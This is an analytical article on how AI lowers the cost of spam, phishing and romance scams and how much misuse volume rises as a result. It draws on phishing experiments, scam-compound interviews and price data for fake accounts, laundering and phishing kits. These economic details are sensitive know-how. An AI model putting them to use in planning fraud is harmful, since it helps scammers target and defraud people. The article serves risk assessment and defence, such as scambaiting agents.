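# How much AI misuse grows when it gets cheaper: the cost elasticity of spam, fraud and harassment

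## What uplift estimates measure and what an elasticity adds

The cost elasticity of AI misuse is the percentage by which the number of spam messages, scam calls, abusive images and similar acts rises when the cost of committing one of them falls by one percent. Economists use elasticities to predict, for example, how many more loaves a baker will sell after cutting the price of bread. The measure matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text for next to nothing, and related models produce voices and pictures just as cheaply. A fraudster can use such a model to write better messages or to send more of them. Most research on misuse has measured the improvement in quality.

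Here, an attempt is one message, call, image or other act of misuse aimed at a target, whether or not it succeeds. Misuse volume (V) is the total number of attempts by all actors in a period.

Suppose a model makes scam messages a hundred times cheaper to write. Researchers have already built something close to this. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails (fraudulent messages that lure the reader into clicking a link) to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes researching each recipient online and two minutes writing. Software running on freely available language models did the same job for just under three cents an email. At $26 an hour, the researcher's seven minutes cost about three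 dollars, roughly a hundred times as much.

How much automation reduces the cost of spear phishing depends heavily on the wage for manual work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that the manual version takes 34 minutes of work per target, while the automated version costs four cents. The automated version is about 480 times cheaper at the average US wage and 77 times cheaper at the average Russian wage.

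Of the employees who got a personal email written by a model, 10.0 percent clicked, compared with about 4 percent for generic emails and 24.2 percent for personal emails written by hand. These click rates measure how well a message works on its recipient. They can't be used to estimate how many more messages scammers will send now that each costs three cents, because the researchers fixed the number of emails at one per employee, or 7,741 in total, regardless of cost.

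Surveys are even further removed from the sender's decision about how many messages to send. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 working adults in the United States rate AI-written phishing emails containing four levels of workplace detail. Each added level raised the odds of a participant choosing "open the link" by 28 percent. The participants knew the emails were fake, and the researchers say they did not design the study to estimate success in real inboxes. They also warn that cheaper generation does not make every message convincing. A larger sample would make the 28 percent estimate more precise, but it would not show how many messages senders would send.

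### Uplift and marginal risk

Such tests look for what is usually called uplift, the improvement in a misuser's results from using an AI system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as "the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm" with a frontier model (one of the most capable available) beyond what conventional tools already allow. It recommends at least three experimental conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio U is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it, so a U of 1 means no help and a U of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people without the model score zero, U goes to infinity, which the paper treats as a flag for a new capability.

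This definition applies to one user or team doing a task set by an experimenter. In the public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues review, the scores measure things like the quality of a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, the accuracy of answers to risky questions, or the completion of a hacking exercise. The ratios they list range from 0.94 to 2.5. They also allow a base measure such as items processed per minute, so U could in principle show that a scammer can now write a hundred messages in the time one used to take. But that would still measure capacity, and someone able to send a hundred times as many messages may send three times as many, or the same number in less time.

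The omission is arguably tolerable for biological weapons, where the worry is that a single attempt might succeed, but less so for spam and fraud, which do harm through the volume of attempts.

A second concept, marginal risk, is wider. It is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built an assessment framework around it. They had in mind general-purpose models whose internal parameters anyone can download, but the six steps suit any model:

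1. Threat identification: name the form of misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and the actors with their resources.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this misuse goes on without the model.
3. Existing defences: describe the filters, laws and other measures that already limit it.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: show what the model adds, given the existing risk and the existing defences.
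5. Ease of defence: consider how defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the analysis takes for granted.

The paper checks seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and finds six of them incomplete. A change in misuse volume would belong under the fourth step, and the paper does consider volume in places, such as its warning that AI-generated child sexual abuse material may overwhelm law enforcement. But an analyst can complete all six steps without stating a number of attempts.

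One of Kapoor and colleagues' seven verdicts comes very close to addressing the missing elasticity. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates that a propaganda post costs about $0.44 when a person writes it and about $0.01 when a model does. More realistically, a person would approve the model's drafts. If three in four drafts are usable, this cuts the cost of content by about two thirds, which saves more than $3 million over a campaign of ten million tweets. Kapoor and colleagues object that this shows only that content gets cheaper, and that the analysis leaves out demand for the content and the cost of distributing it.

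Musser wanted to know how much propagandists could save, so it was reasonable to compare two campaigns of equal length. But a propagandist who can save $3 million may either keep the money or spend the old content budget on thirty million tweets. That choice determines most of the effect on the public, and it depends on demand as well as on the price of a tweet.

### Expected harm and the volume elasticity

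Expected harm over a period is the product of three factors:

H = V × p × D

Here V is the number of attempts, p the success probability (the chance that one attempt achieves its aim) and D the average damage per success. Comparing the world with a model (subscript 1) to the world without it (subscript 0) gives

H1/H0 = (V1/V0) × (p1/p0) × (D1/D0)

The first ratio, V1/V0, is the volume uplift, and the second, p1/p0, is the efficacy uplift. Some quantitative risk models already contain a volume factor, such as those in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). A persuasiveness test estimates only p1/p0, so reading its result as the change in harm assumes that volume stays the same (V1/V0 = 1).

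The elasticity links V to cost. Let C be the cost per attempt, which covers everything an attempt costs the misuser: labour, accounts, delivery, collecting the money, the risk of punishment. The volume elasticity is

ε = −d ln V / d ln C

The minus sign makes ε positive when volume rises as cost falls. For small changes it reads as a percentage: at ε = 0.5, a one percent fall in cost brings half a percent more attempts. Large changes need more care. Multiplying a 99 percent fall in cost by 0.5 would suggest about 50 percent more attempts, which is far too few, because the effect compounds along the way. If ε stays constant over the whole range, the correct expression is

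V1/V0 = (C0/C1)^ε

Holding attempts fixed means assuming ε = 0, since any number raised to the power zero is 1. If ε = 1, volume rises in proportion as cost falls, so cutting the cost per message to a hundredth produces a hundred times as many messages. Total spending on misuse is V × C. When cost falls, misusers keep all the savings if ε = 0. If ε = 1, they spend all the savings on more attempts, and total spending stays the same. If ε is above 1, total spending rises, which can happen when the lower cost makes unprofitable misuse profitable.

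The table gives a worked example of a hundredfold fall in the cost per attempt. The last column uses success rates from Czybik and colleagues, with a click counted as a success and damage per success held constant. Hand-written personal emails got 24 clicks from 100 sent, and model-written ones got 330 clicks from 3,310 sent. The efficacy uplift is the model-written click rate divided by the hand-written rate, or 0.42.

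| ε | Volume, as a multiple of before | Total spending, as a share of before | Harm, as a multiple of before, if efficacy uplift is 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 42 |

If the number of attempts stays fixed, switching from human to machine writing cuts harm by more than half, because the machine's emails work less than half as well. At ε = 0.5, the same switch quadruples harm. Harm increases once the elasticity exceeds about 0.19, which is small by the standards of most arguments about whether AI will greatly increase fraud. An analyst who measured efficacy perfectly but ignored volume could therefore get even the direction of the change wrong.

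The example has weak points. One expert wrote all 100 of the manual emails, so the 24 percent is a rough figure, and a click doesn't always lead to a loss. The table also applies the hundredfold fall to the whole cost per attempt, although the experiment shows it only for the writing. Musser points out that for some operations, maintaining fake accounts and finding channels may cost more than the content does. The size of the fall also depends on which method the personalised email is compared with. At three cents, it is no cheaper than a generic email that a scammer writes once and sends to everybody, so any added harm over the generic email has to come from a better click rate.

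Treating ε as constant is an assumption. Misusers may respond strongly when the cost of an attempt falls from three dollars to thirty cents, and hardly at all when it falls from thirty cents to three cents. An average elasticity over the range can still be calculated from volume and cost before and after the fall, as ln(V1/V0) divided by ln(C0/C1), but it may not hold for the next fall in cost. The formula doesn't work if V0 was zero, meaning nobody made attempts of this kind at the old cost.

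### More actors, or more attempts from each

Volume can grow because more people take up misuse or because those already at it do more. Writing N for the number of actors and a for the average number of attempts each makes, V = N × a. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the elasticity splits in the same way:

ε = ε_N + ε_a

A total elasticity of 0.5 might consist of 0.2 from new actors and 0.3 from more attempts per actor. If cost fell a hundredfold, there would be 2.5 times as many actors, each making about four times as many attempts, so total attempts would rise tenfold.

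The split between newcomers and established operations matters because their attempts may differ. Newcomers may be less practised, which would lower the average success probability as volume rose. They may also be unknown to the police and the platforms. An established operation that quadruples its output keeps its skill and leaves more traces of the same kind.

Uplift experiments provide evidence about entry only by identifying people who could now join. Vaccaro and colleagues do this when they find a person who scores zero alone and succeeds with the model. An experiment that recruits its participants and assigns them the task cannot measure how many such people exist or how many of them would want to join.

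### Sent, delivered, seen, successful

An attempt can fail because it is not delivered, because the recipient does not see it, or because the recipient sees it and does nothing. The success probability p is therefore the share of attempts delivered, times the share of those that the recipient sees, times the share of those seen that work. Exposure is the number of attempts a potential victim sees.

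*Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) reported opens and clicks separately. Of 1,350 students sent a phishing email, 1,246 opened it and 741 clicked, so the click rate was 55 percent of emails sent and 59 percent of emails opened. The gap between these two rates can be much wider. In the 2024 spear-phishing experiment, only 60 of 101 participants showed any sign of activity after signing up, and its authors suspect that some of the rest do not check their email regularly.

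Even a careful study can mix rates per email sent with rates per email delivered. Czybik and colleagues divide clicks by emails sent to get their 10.0 percent rate for personalised emails, but divide by emails delivered for generic ones. The personalised rate is 10.4 percent per email delivered, and the two generic rates drop to 3.0 and 3.6 percent per email sent.

Each stage can respond differently to volume, and the experiments suppress most of that response. Czybik and colleagues put their sending server on the spam filter's list of approved senders, so it couldn't block their emails. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged one email in 3,949. But they note that a filter could have detected the repeated sender names, and such patterns become easier to spot as a campaign grows. Scammers already pay for new internet domains because filters block overused ones, and the 2024 experiment's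 cost estimate includes a cent per email for this.

Recipients' behaviour may change too. In two training exercises at the German university in 2024, template emails drew clicks from 5.3 and 7.0 percent of recipients. A similar template drew clicks from 4.1 percent in the later study. The authors think staff may have learned to recognise this type of email, though holidays and dead accounts could also explain the drop.

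An elasticity therefore applies to the stage at which the counting was done. Suppose cost falls a hundredfold and senders respond with ε = 0.5, sending ten times as many messages. If filters now let through half the share of messages they used to, and recipients look at a third of the share they used to, successful frauds rise by a factor of about 1.7. An analyst would compute an elasticity of 0.5 from the senders' logs and 0.11 from victims' reports.

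## How much of the cost of an attempt AI removes

AI lowers the generation cost, the part of the cost per attempt spent on producing text, images, voices or code. The misuser still has to buy accounts, get messages delivered and collect the money, so cutting the generation cost by a factor of a hundred cuts the total by a smaller factor. How far the total falls depends on the cost share (s), which is generation cost as a fraction of the cost per attempt.

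Write G for generation cost and R for everything else, so that C = G + R and s = G/C. A one percent fall in G then lowers C by s percent, and each percent off C raises volume by ε percent. The elasticity of volume to generation cost is therefore

−d ln V / d ln G = s × ε

This holds for small changes. If generation becomes k times cheaper and R stays the same, the new cost per attempt, as a fraction of the old, is

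C1/C0 = s/k + (1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − 1/k)

| Cost share s | Fall in cost per attempt, k = 8 | Fall in cost per attempt, k = 100 | Volume multiple, k = 100 and ε = 0.5 | Volume multiple, k = 100 and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 50% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 79% | 2.2 | 4.8 |

If text accounts for a share s of the cost of an attempt, even free text can't lower that cost by more than s. Once text is several times cheaper to generate, the saving depends much more on s than on any further fall in the price of text.

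In the earlier phishing example, with ε = 0.5, volume rose tenfold and harm quadrupled. If generation is 80 percent of the cost, volume rises only 2.2 times and, with the same efficacy uplift of 0.42, harm falls by about 8 percent. For harm to rise, ε must be a little over 0.55, compared with 0.19 in the original example. If generation is only 5 percent of the cost, ε would have to be about 17.

Each further fall in the cost of generation also saves less. After a hundredfold fall from s = 0.8, generation makes up under 4 percent of the remaining cost, so a second hundredfold fall would cut that cost by less than 4 percent.

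### The costs in order

A scam starts with a list of targets. Scammers get personal data from breaches, social media and data brokers, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security institute. AI doesn't make a stolen list cheaper, but it does reduce the work of researching each target to write a personal message. That research took five of the seven minutes spent on each hand-written email in the German phishing experiment. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models write emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough. This research counts as part of generation cost because it goes into the message.

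Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues estimate that each email costs $0.002 to $0.004 to write. That looks too low for GPT-4, the most expensive model they used. On average, it took in 553 tokens (word fragments) per email at a quoted price of $10 per million and produced 208 at $30 per million, which comes to about $0.012. At either figure, the text costs no more than about $0.01 per email, the amount the 2024 spear-phishing estimate allowed for fresh internet domains. They conclude that the attacker's main difficulty is now delivery.

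Fake accounts are another cost. Most platforms text a code to new users to check that they have a phone number, and vendors sell the service of receiving these codes for fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports average prices per verification over a year of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face photo ID rules. WhatsApp verifications average $1.02 worldwide. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one big provider and over 90 percent with another.

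Buying a ready-made account can cost far more than creating a new one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* counted 38,253 accounts for sale in 2024 at a total price of more than $64 million, an average of about $1,700 each. A spammer who expects to lose an account within a day has little reason to pay that much.

Delivering each message is cheap when the volume is large. Asia Times reports that some of the phishing kits behind the fake road-toll texts sent to Americans probably cost under $500, and that one toll campaign allegedly sent as many as 330,000 texts in a single day. At that volume, a $500 kit used for just one day costs about 0.15 cents per text. Senders also need phone numbers, which they must replace as phone companies block them. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes rented numbers, disposable SIM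 cards and shared web hosting as widely available and cheap. AI can help messages get past filters by wording each copy differently, but it doesn't supply the phone numbers.

If the target answers, a person or a program has to reply. The cost of replying differs more between kinds of scam than any other cost, and AI can greatly reduce it.

The scammer then has to collect the money without losing it to a frozen account. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes how scam operations in Southeast Asia do this. An intermediary called a gateway company finds a network of launderers, who pass the victim's payment through a series of mule accounts, which are bank accounts they have bought from individuals, hijacked, or opened through shell companies. The intermediary and the launderers each take a fee that depends on the amount, the countries involved and the risk.

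Drug-money laundering is the best guide to the size of such fees. According to an indictment quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Chinese-run networks charge 0.5 to 2 percent to move cartel cash in the United States, while traditional launderers charge 5 to 10 percent or more. Laundering scam proceeds may cost more because victims complain to their banks.

Scammers pay a laundering fee only when an attempt succeeds, so the average fee per attempt depends on the success rate. Investment Executive reports an average loss of $2,764 per scam in 2025, based on data from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. If one attempt in 10,000 brings in that much, a 10 percent fee adds an average of about 2.8 cents per attempt, more than twice the cost of the most expensive GPT-4 email. AI doesn't lower the fee, and if it raised the success rate, scammers would pay more in fees per attempt.

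The last cost is the risk of punishment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than 0.05 percent of romance-baiting scammers ever get caught. Part of the reason is that operators pay for protection, and a better chatbot doesn't change the price. Amerhauser and Thill report a trafficking victim's account of a compound manager in Cambodia who paid the local police $30,000 a month.

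### Bulk spam and romance scams

Text for bulk spam was nearly free before language models existed. Suppose a spammer spends $500 on a kit and an hour writing a template, valued at the $26 an hour used earlier for the researcher's time. Writing is then 5 percent of the total, and less once the cost of phone numbers and sending is included. The top row of the table shows this case. With ε = 1, making the template free would raise volume by about 5 percent.

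Romance and investment scams work differently. The scammer befriends the target over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. The fake investment website itself costs little: one trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy sells for a little over $200. Most of the work is conversation. (For these scams it makes sense to count the whole approach to one target, with all the messages that follow, as one attempt.)

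Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. They divide the scam into three stages. In the first, workers send opening messages to large numbers of people and drop those who seem poor or suspicious. In the second, they build trust with those who remain. In the third, senior specialists take over and extract the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages. They followed playbooks in their chats, and one survivor described copying and pasting from scripted dialogues, though the training also covered how to give a target "emotional value".

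This 87 percent is a share of staff, not of cost. Amerhauser and Thill report wages of $300 to $700 a month where bosses pay anything at all, which allows a rough conversion. At $500, the division's 261 chat workers would cost about $130,000 a month. The total also includes $30,000 for the police and the wages of the 39 other staff. If those staff earn the same as the chat workers, chat labour is 73 percent of the total. If they earn five times as much, which seems more likely for managers who also take a percentage of the proceeds, it is 51 percent.

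Both figures are rough because they combine prices from different compounds. Including rent and laundering would lower labor's share of the cost, while including the cost of acquiring workers would raise it, because compounds in Myanmar reportedly pay up to $10,000 for a person, which is more than a year's wages. Even so, a share of around half or more is ten times the share in bulk spam.

AI saves less on writing when scam centres pay low wages. One scam worker described by Amerhauser and Thill earned $600 a month for 70-hour weeks, or about $2 an hour. At that wage, seven minutes on a personal email cost 23 cents instead of three dollars, so the three-cent machine version costs about an eighth as much rather than a hundredth. If writing is half the cost of an attempt, the lower wage makes little difference, because AI cuts the cost per attempt by 44 percent instead of 50.

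Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to run whole conversations, which would put k below 1. A long chat costs more to automate than a single email because the model has to read a summary of the relationship and the latest messages before each reply. The interviews date from late 2024 and 2025, and the researchers expect models to become cheaper than trafficked labour as model prices fall.

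Meanwhile, workers use AI to handle more chats themselves. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish drafts, translate and suggest replies. Some operations were testing whether one worker could use a model to answer several victims at once. If that doubled the number of targets per worker, k would be 2, and at s = 0.5 the cost per attempt would fall by a quarter.

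### Whether the other costs form a bottleneck

The formula assumes that R, the cost of everything except generation, stays the same as volume grows. A sceptic can object that phone numbers, mule accounts and skilled closers are scarce, so more attempts would bid up their prices until the saving on text was gone, and volume would barely grow.

Account prices respond only slightly to demand. The University of Cambridge researchers found that the price of a fake account rose by 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram in the 30 days before national elections, probably because influence campaigns were buying. Sellers also stock millions of verifications for the US and the UK. Amerhauser and Thill describe laundering networks that grew and became more professional as scam operations sent them more business.

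Crackdowns have not removed that capacity for long. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to the US Senate by the head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, describes Telegram's removal of accounts belonging to Huione Guarantee, a marketplace where launderers advertised. The vendors carried on elsewhere, largely uninterrupted. Burns Koven also found that scams that had paid AI vendors in cryptocurrency received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for scams with no visible link to an AI vendor. AI may not have caused the difference, since bigger operations may be more likely to buy AI tools. Still, the comparison shows that some operations can collect nine times as many payments as others without running out of ways to launder them.

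The tightest limit seems to be the number of closers, the specialists who handle the final stage. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that this stage was too important to hand to a machine, because a mistake there wastes weeks of work. An operation that used AI to win the trust of twice as many victims would need more closers or would have to pass over the less promising victims.

The usual reply to the bottleneck objection is that AI agents now also answer victims, translate and open accounts. The evidence that they can answer victims is fairly good. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was a language model. On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46 percent complied with the model and 18 percent with the human. The human partners had only six hours of training, and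 the two apps were different, so the gap may not carry over to professional scammers. But a model that can keep a stranger's trust for a week can do much of the second stage. Translation is already routine and lets the same workers reach victims who speak Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

AI removes a smaller share of the cost of creating a phone-verified account, because the phone number is the main expense. *Identity Amortization* (2026) breaks down that cost using older published prices. Paying a person to solve the CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to keep bots out, costs 0.07 cents, an email account costs 0.5 cents, and a phone verification code costs 14 cents. An agent that did everything except supply the phone number would save 4 percent. If the scammer instead buys a 14-cent SIM card and uses it for five accounts, the number costs 2.8 cents per account and the agent could save 17 percent.

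Automation may save more on costs unrelated to text. A compound pays for dormitories, guards, food and smugglers because it holds hundreds of people. In Shwe Kokko, a scam hub in Myanmar, an armed group charged a tax of about $248 on every worker in 2024. The formula puts these costs in R, yet having software do the chatting would remove much of them and reduce the exposure to police raids. USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reported in March 2026 that the syndicates are rapidly adopting AI tools, partly to stay ahead of possible crackdowns.

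## When one more attempt is worth making

For a sender who wants money, a lower cost changes the number of attempts only if it turns some losing attempts into paying ones. An attempt on a particular target pays, on average, when

p × v > C

Here v is the money a success would bring the sender, and p and C are the success probability and the cost per attempt, as before. If one target in 1,000 pays $500, an attempt brings in 50 cents on average, so it is worth making if it costs 40 cents but not if it costs 60. This break-even rule ignores crowding, in which one sender's messages make everyone else's less likely to succeed.

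Suppose the sender works through the targets from most to least valuable. The last one worth an attempt has a value of exactly C/p. When C falls, this cut-off falls too, and the number of new attempts depends on how many targets lie just below the old cut-off. If 1,000 targets lie above it and another 12 lie within one percent below it, a one percent fall in C raises volume by 1.2 percent, so ε is 1.2. If no targets lie in that band, ε is zero and the sender keeps the saving.

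### Poorer targets and the elasticity

Write v(n) for the value of the nth target on the list, and suppose that this value falls by η percent for each one percent rise in n. In symbols, v(n) = A × n^(−η), where A is a constant. The sender stops at n = V, where the next attempt only just breaks even:

p × A × V^(−η) = C

Solving for V gives

V = (pA/C)^(1/η)

A one percent fall in C therefore raises V by 1/η percent, so

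ε = 1/η

If targets quickly become less worthwhile down the list, η is large and volume hardly responds to cost. The elasticity is 0.5 when η = 2, and 2 when η = 0.5.

Take ε = 1.2 as an illustration, which makes η about 0.83. If the cost per attempt falls tenfold, volume rises by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16. (A fall that large requires generation to be at least nine tenths of the cost.) To find the sender's total takings, add up p × v over every target attempted:

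takings = p × A × V^(1−η) / (1−η)

Since 1 − η is one sixth, revenue grows only as the sixth root of the number of attempts. Sixteen times as many attempts bring in about 1.6 times as much money. The sender now tries about 15 new targets for every old one, and the average new target brings in about 4 percent as much as the average old one.

In the formula for expected harm, H = V × p × D, the average damage per success D falls to a tenth in this example. An analyst who kept D fixed would predict a sixteenfold rise in losses when the true rise is 1.6-fold. Dollars lost may be a poor measure of harm, though, because the new victims are poorer and may suffer more from losing a given sum. And if each message also takes a little of its recipient's time, that harm grows with the number of messages.

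Real address lists are also finite. Once every known address is worth emailing, a further fall in cost can't add recipients, so the sender can only email the same people again. Bulk spam reached this point long ago. One pharmacy campaign in 2008 sent 347.6 million emails to 213.8 million different addresses.

### Better messages also bring more attempts

V depends on the ratio p/C, so doubling the success probability raises volume exactly as much as halving the cost. If p changes by the same factor for every target,

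V1/V0 = (p1/p0 × C0/C1)^ε

Efficacy uplift therefore increases volume uplift, so a persuasiveness test gives information about both. At ε = 1.2, doubling p (the chance that an attempt succeeds) or halving C (the cost of an attempt) multiplies the number of attempts by about 2.3. Doubling p multiplies takings by about 2.3 as well, because the old targets also pay more often, but halving C raises takings by only 15 percent.

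The link changes the earlier phishing example, in which machine-written emails cost a hundredth as much as hand-written ones and had 0.42 times the click rate. That calculation assumed that volume responds only to cost. If the sender also considers the lower click rate, then at ε = 0.5 they send 6.5 times as many emails instead of ten times as many, and clicks rise by a factor of 2.7 instead of 4.2. Clicks now increase only if the elasticity is above 0.23, up from 0.19.

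### What a spam email earned

In the 2000s, advertising by post cost at least $250 per thousand letters, and about 2 percent of recipients responded, so each response cost around $12. Spam delivery reportedly sold for a bit under $80 per million emails, some 3,000 times less per message. At that price, a sender can afford to email people who will almost certainly ignore the message.

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam led to an attempted purchase. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam for an online pharmacy. Their machines relayed commands within the network and changed the links in the emails to lead to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's site. Over 26 days, they counted how many emails got through each stage, from sending to attempted purchase.

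| Stage | Number | Per million sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 1,000,000 |
| Accepted by a mail server | 82.7 million | 238,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.08 |

The 28 orders amounted to one sale per 12.4 million emails. They were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. A spammer working on commission kept at most about half, so the break-even price of delivery was roughly $4 per million. At the going rate of $80 per million, the sender would have spent nearly $1,000 on delivery for each sale of about $100. Even a rate of $20 to $50 per million would have been five to thirteen times the break-even price.

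The estimate rests on only 28 attempted purchases, so chance alone could put the break-even price anywhere from about $2.60 to $5.70. The copied site also showed an error at checkout, so nobody knows how many of the 28 would have completed the purchase. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

Storm kept sending this spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid nobody for delivery. Their main expense would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers, while the campaign took in an estimated $7,000 a day. One more email costs such an operator almost nothing, so the break-even rule applies to the choice of whether to run a botnet at all.

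Someone renting delivery for a campaign with these returns would send nothing at $80, $40 or $10 per million, then start sending at about $4. The elasticity is zero as the price falls from $80 to $10, but enormous near the $4 threshold. Across many campaigns with different returns, the jump would be smoother, but a historical estimate can still miss it if prices have not yet fallen far enough for a large group of campaigns to become profitable. Cheaper text would not have helped the spammers using Storm much, since it already varied its emails automatically from templates.

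*The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) estimates that society loses $100 for every $1 of profit to a spammer, about three times the ratio for car theft. Most of the people who bear this cost never buy anything. The ratio is an average, and it could well be higher for additional spam. In the example with ε = 1.2, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the sender's profit by 1.6 and the number of messages by 16. If every message did the same harm, the ratio would rise from 100 to about 1,000.

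### Why some scammers want fewer replies

An advance-fee scam promises a share of a stolen fortune in return for money up front. The opening email costs almost nothing to send, but once somebody answers, the scammer may spend weeks writing back and forth with a person who never pays.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this to explain why scammers name a country so widely associated with fraud. On one website that collected such emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and a further 34 percent another West African country. By then, Google suggested the search "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria". A scammer who invents a dead general and a secret deposit box could just as easily claim to be writing from Switzerland. Herley argues that the absurd story is useful because it puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer has fewer conversations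 with people who would back out before paying.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let d be the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, B the net gain from each payer, and r the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everybody is profitable if d × B exceeds (1 − d) × r, which is the same as

d > r / (B + r)

If one person in 100 would pay, the gain from a payer has to be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation. When payers are rarer than that, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue, using whatever signs of gullibility and money are available. Lowering the standard a little adds some payers and some non-payers. The scammer should stop lowering it when the gain from the added payers just equals the cost of the added non-payers:

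(added share of payers) / (added share of non-payers) = (1 − d)/d × r/B

When the right-hand side is high, the scammer has to be very selective. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100 would pay and the gain is nine times the cost of a wasted conversation, so the right-hand side is 11. A randomly chosen payer looks more promising than a randomly chosen non-payer 90 percent of the time. The scammer then profits most by pursuing only 34 percent of the payers and 1.3 percent of everyone else.

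AI lowers r. The lower rows of this table are for conversations that are ten and then a hundred times cheaper, with the gain and the quality of the sorting unchanged.

| Gain, as a multiple of the cost of a conversation | Payers pursued | Non-payers pursued | Share of all people pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 90 | 80% | 17% | 17.5% |
| 900 | 98% | 62% | 62.6% |

After the first tenfold fall in cost, the scammer pursues about 11 times as many people, an elasticity slightly above 1. The number of victims rises only 2.4 times, an elasticity of about 0.4, because the scammer was already pursuing the best prospects. The next tenfold fall brings 3.6 times as many conversations and 1.2 times as many victims, after which there is hardly anyone left to find.

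If replying cost scammers nothing, their opening emails would also change. Herley expects that a less outlandish letter would draw more replies, including more from people who would pay, but that the extra conversations would cost more than they brought in. Free conversations would remove that reason for telling an absurd story. Recipients would then lose a warning sign that has protected most of them, even if scammers sent no more opening emails than before, so counting emails would not reveal the change.

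A scammer who uses AI still pays for the tokens in every conversation, as *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) points out. The paper tests whether commercially hosted models can run a marketplace scam that asks the buyer for a delivery fee. The model can also appear to follow the scammer's instructions to the end without taking the buyer's money, in which case the scammer has paid for a conversation that could not have earned anything.

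Defenders can use cheap conversation too. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models AI agents that pose as victims to waste scammers' time and get them to reveal information such as their mule accounts. The scammer has to keep judging whether the other party is real, and the paper calls this screening "both rational and costly". Fake victims lower d in Herley's formula. If they make real payers ten times rarer among the people a scammer could pursue, they almost exactly cancel a tenfold fall in the cost of a conversation, and the scammer goes back to pursuing 34 percent of real payers. This assumes the fakes look no more promising than ordinary non-payers. Agents that acted gullible convincingly would be harder to screen out and would hurt the scammer more.

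The break-even rule also applies only if a scammer can afford enough attempts to get close to the average result. Herley considers a scammer who spends $20 on each target and finds someone who pays once in 1,000 tries. With a budget of $10,000, the scammer has a 60 percent chance of running out of money before finding anyone. At $2 per target, the same budget buys 5,000 tries, and the chance of finding nobody drops below 1 percent. Cheaper attempts can therefore bring in small operators for whom the scam was already profitable on average but too risky to start.

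### What a click on a phishing email is worth

The German university experiment gives figures for choosing between three kinds of email. Czybik and colleagues searched the web for every employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 people, roughly half the staff. They sent 600 of them a generic email as a comparison and the rest a personal one. The 3,731 people without public information also got a generic email, either a fake password notice based on the university's earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

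The software read the first five search results for each recipient's email address. Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware then picked out facts about the person, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender and composed the message. Preparing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about $100 to rent. Search fees added $20, bringing the total to about three cents per email. The click rates were 3.9 percent for generic emails, 10.0 percent for AI-personalised emails and 24.2 percent for human-personalised ones.

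These rates could be too low for a real attack, because the university had warned staff a week earlier that phishing training was coming. The researchers also expect stronger models to do better, and a small trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles. But the rates could also be too high, because the emails were allowed through the spam filter.

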